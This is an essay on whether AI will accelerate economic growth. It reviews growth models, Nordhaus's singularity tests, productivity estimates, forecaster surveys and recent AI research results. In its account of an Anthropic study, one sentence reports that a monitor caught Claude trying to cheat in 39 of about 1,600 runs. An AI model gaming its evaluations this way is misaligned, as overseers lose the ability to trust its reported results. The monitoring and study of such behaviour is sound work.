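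The economist Benjamin Jones says his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is mental, but the gains could be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

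This is compatible with the rapid software progress that Davidson and colleagues simulate. Getting from better software to better drugs, materials and robots is harder. Even a tenfold speed-up in one of those fields would not make the economy grow ten times as fast, because production has bottlenecks too.

Benjamin Jones assumes a fixed budget, which leaves out the loop from higher output to more research spending, so his multiples may understate the effect once that loop starts. But they describe only the initial speed-up, and the gain in the growth rate fades if ideas keep getting harder to find.

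### Does past automation predict AI?

Jones and Tonetti assume that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier machines did, or at most as computers did through the computer industry. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) replies to the January version of their paper that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, all research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task, but firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also cannot represent AI that improves AI, because it treats an idea for better AI like any other idea.

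Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose numbers rise with investment. Jones and Tonetti's model already lets machines completely replace people at any task where the machines are cheap enough, so extra machines alone would not change much. The model lacks a worker that firms can copy and move to almost any job. Coey admits that listing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

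Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI already differs from past automation, because about a decade ago it began to apply what it learned in one task to others. Earlier machines did one job each, so engineers had to automate tasks one by one. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. The post predicts robots that can match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

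Nearly all of the difference comes from the forecasts for robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. The main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, and the post assumes this progress will carry over to physical work. Seventy years of slow automation doesn't rule that out, but progress on computer tasks is weak evidence about how soon robots will be able to do physical jobs like rewiring.

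The post is more convincing when it argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If machines can do every task, firms can divide new machines among all the tasks, so doubling the machines doubles output however easily one task can replace another. The elasticity would matter again for anything that machines cannot multiply, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the main limits on growth after 2030.

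## Evidence on whether AI can replace researchers and speed up growth

The two sides disagree mainly about how long some essential tasks in research and production will still require people. By late 2026 AI had helped solve a famous mathematical problem and had beaten experienced researchers on some well-defined projects. It was still poor at judging which projects were worth doing, and in many sciences it had to wait for physical experiments. None of these results measures economic growth, which has so far changed little.

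### What AI can do in research

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematics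 suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. It is one of the fields where Benjamin Jones expected enormous gains.

AI has also done well in experimental research when the experiments run on a computer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten faults in small AI models, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, measured the result on public tests and tried again. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, depending on the fault. On deception, Claude averaged 85%, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers.

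The study's conditions favoured Claude. In one run it made more than 150 attempts at the deception problem and saw how each one scored. The study's 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their proposals after a test. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one, so much of its lead over the average researcher may come from trying many ideas and keeping the best. That is still an advantage if attempts are cheap. In an earlier experiment, 800 hours of work by similar AI agents cost Anthropic about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training the models they studied.

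Claude mostly refined what people had already invented. Of its proposals on flattery, 98% used a single published technique. People had also chosen the faults and the tests. An AI monitor caught Claude trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs.

One part of the study comes close to the loop in which AI improves AI. Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the same kinds of fault in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But this work improved the stronger model's behavior, whereas the loop requires AI that makes its successors more capable or cheaper to run.

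Choosing what to work on is harder to automate, because no test gives the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They used 92 pairs that experienced researchers had confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at other tasks. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But when Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November, one scored below chance and the other two scored near it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

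With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The researchers' judgement was not very reliable either, since they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals in pairs. The 77% applies to cases chosen because people felt sure about them. Still, models do seem to approve proposals too easily. When 12 leading models judged machine learning proposals, they approved 74% of those that human reviewers had considered unsound. Prompting them to be harsher cut this to 20%, but they then approved only 36% of the sound ones.

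Poor judgement matters less when a bad idea wastes a few hours of computing than when it wastes a year in a laboratory. In materials science, for example, Google DeepMind's AI system GNoME suggests new materials for uses such as vehicles. Aghion and Bunel (2024) point out in *AI and Growth* that experiments still have to confirm its several million candidates. However quickly AI suggests candidates, those experiments limit the speed of discovery, unless predictions become good enough to make most of the experiments unnecessary.

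AI can already replace researchers in much of proposing, testing and refining ideas when a computer can score the result. Nobody has shown that it can replace them across a whole field of laboratory science.

### Nordhaus's tests

If AI started to speed up the whole economy, official statistics would eventually show it. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) works out what signs to look for in them. Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean a point after which growth rises rapidly because improvements in computing build on one another.

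*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation from the paper. The number of workers stays fixed, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software, is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, the share of income going to machines rises as they improve, so growth accelerates even though the pace of invention stays constant. A 10% improvement in machines adds about 3.3% to output when their share is a third and about 9% when it is 90%, even before firms invest the extra output in more machines.

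Nordhaus derived six tests from this kind of model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since rerun some of them.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | How it would appear in the data | Nordhaus, 2021 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | As computing gets cheaper, firms spend a larger share of their money on it | Failed | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Output grows ever faster than the inputs used | Failed | Neutral |
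| Capital's share of income rises | Owners of machines earn more of each dollar, and workers less | Passed | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio of capital to output rises, and rises faster over time | Failed | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital's share rises | Computers and software make up more of the total capital stock | Passed | Mild to strong evidence |
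| Official statistics miss more of the growth | The gap between measured and actual productivity widens | Failed | Dropped: hard to measure |

Productivity growth was slowing, when it should have been rising if a singularity were close. Capital's share was growing, but too slowly to suggest that one was near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, summarizes the paper's conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

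The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the tests and adds other measures, such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12 indicators. In July 2026 the lab rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It found no decisive evidence overall.

The lab had sensible reasons for dropping three of the four tests that had failed in 2021. For example, machines might accumulate before they raise output much, but once they drive growth, each machine should produce more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. But the new list leaves out most of the evidence that Nordhaus counted against a singularity.

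A strong rating also doesn't necessarily reflect a recent change. For each indicator, the lab simulates what would have happened if its trend had stopped in 2010, and rates a value at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations as strong evidence. Both indicators with strong ratings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have drifted upwards for decades, which can be enough to pass this test. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would be rated mild or strong by chance. Six received those ratings, but several of them measure much the same thing.

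The lab also measures how much of the spending on a product ends up paying for capital instead of labour, across the whole supply chain. This share is more directly relevant to the loop from output to AI workers, because if it were 100% for some industry, machines could make more machines without any human work. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century.

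Interest rates might give an earlier warning because they depend on people's expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. The lab uses the ten-year US rate after inflation, which is high but still within its historical range.

In newer figures, output per hour in US business outside farming rose by 2.1% over the full year, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the 2% a year at which US income per person has grown for more than a century. Quarterly figures are volatile, and the third-quarter rate was higher. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter, with output growing at 3.7% and hours worked barely changing.

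Labour's share of income has changed more. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, workers received 54.1% of the output of US non-farm businesses in the first quarter of 2026. This was the lowest share on record, down from 65% in the early 1950s. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows a further fall of 1.6% in the year to the third quarter, or slightly less than one percentage point. That is about six times the average decline since the early 1950s, which was about 0.25% a year. Even at the latest pace, labour's share would take more than 40 years to halve. Higher profit margins, whether or not AI caused them, could also explain part of the fall.

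Ordinary growth in 2026 does little to settle the dispute, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's projections can stay near normal for decades before it explodes, and forecasts of a faster take-off mostly concern the 2030s. The tests would be better at confirming that an acceleration had begun than at predicting one.

### Estimates for the next decade

Some economists estimate the effect of AI by adding up its savings on individual tasks. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, found that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different numbers and got a result ten times as large. The formula multiplies the first four rows of this table:

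| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | Aghion and Bunel, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of these tasks | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
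| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The 60% comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its separate tasks. The next row depends on the price of AI. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, which makes AI worth using for about half of the tasks. Their estimate of the saving on each task includes an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu left out this experiment because its task was so narrow.

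Their assumption about prices is clearly the better one. The share of tasks that AI could affect is harder to judge, because estimates in the studies they cite range from 18.5% to 68%.

Aghion and Bunel compared their estimate with the gains from two earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when electricity spread in the 1920s, and in the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% when computers and the internet spread after 1995. A similar boost from AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Both earlier boosts were temporary, and such gains can take a long time to arrive. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, so owners gained little from electricity until each machine had its own motor and they could rearrange the factory floor into an assembly line.

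Estimates from 2026 are similar. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains for 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year over the next decade, with the largest gains in services that rely on expert knowledge. The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors started from investment in software, data and research, and their central estimate is a gain of up to one point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the announcement of his talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. Anthropic, which has an interest in a high figure, estimates 0.7 to 1.8 points using Acemoglu's method, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Even 1.8 points would raise growth only from about 2% a year to about 4%.

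This method could not produce explosive growth, however capable AI became. If AI did every task and cut labour costs to zero, the first three rows of the table would all be 100%, and the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or 5.7 percentage points a year. The formula weights each saving by the task's present share of the economy, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes. But it leaves out firms that use their extra output to build more AI workers, and it leaves out AI researchers who make the next invention come sooner.

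Aghion and Bunel say that their figures exclude the effect of AI on new ideas. They expect that effect to raise growth permanently but do not estimate by how much. They also say their figures could be too high because a few large companies control most of the data and computing power and could keep new competitors out. Acemoglu's low figure is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2024 would save in existing jobs. It is of very little use for predicting what would happen if AI could do nearly all jobs.

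### What forecasters and AI companies expect

People asked to forecast growth directly also expect a modest increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would be growing by 2.5% a year by 2030. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% in the long run.

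The median respondent in each group also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so doubts about the technology don't fully explain the forecasts. The median forecast was the same for employees of AI companies and academic economists. But the survey ended in February 2026, before the research results described above. The median also doesn't show how likely people think an extreme outcome is, and 2030 is too early for most predictions of explosive growth.

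Senior figures at AI companies have made much bolder predictions about research. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted an AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he said it was the intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

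Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI and raise money from investors who hope it will transform the economy, so both have a reason to sound confident. They also see new models before anyone else. On the evidence so far, "intern" is a fair description of AI, since it can carry out a project well but still needs people to choose good projects and check the work. To do research without people in about two years, AI would need much better judgement than models showed on TASTE.

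Clark's and Pachocki's predictions concern AI research, which people do mostly on computers, and neither includes a figure for economic growth. But they make one of the models easier to test. If Clark is right, AI could be doing all software research by 2029, the main starting condition in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. On that simulation's six-year timetable, growth would become explosive by about 2035, provided AI was also doing a small part of the work in the rest of the economy.
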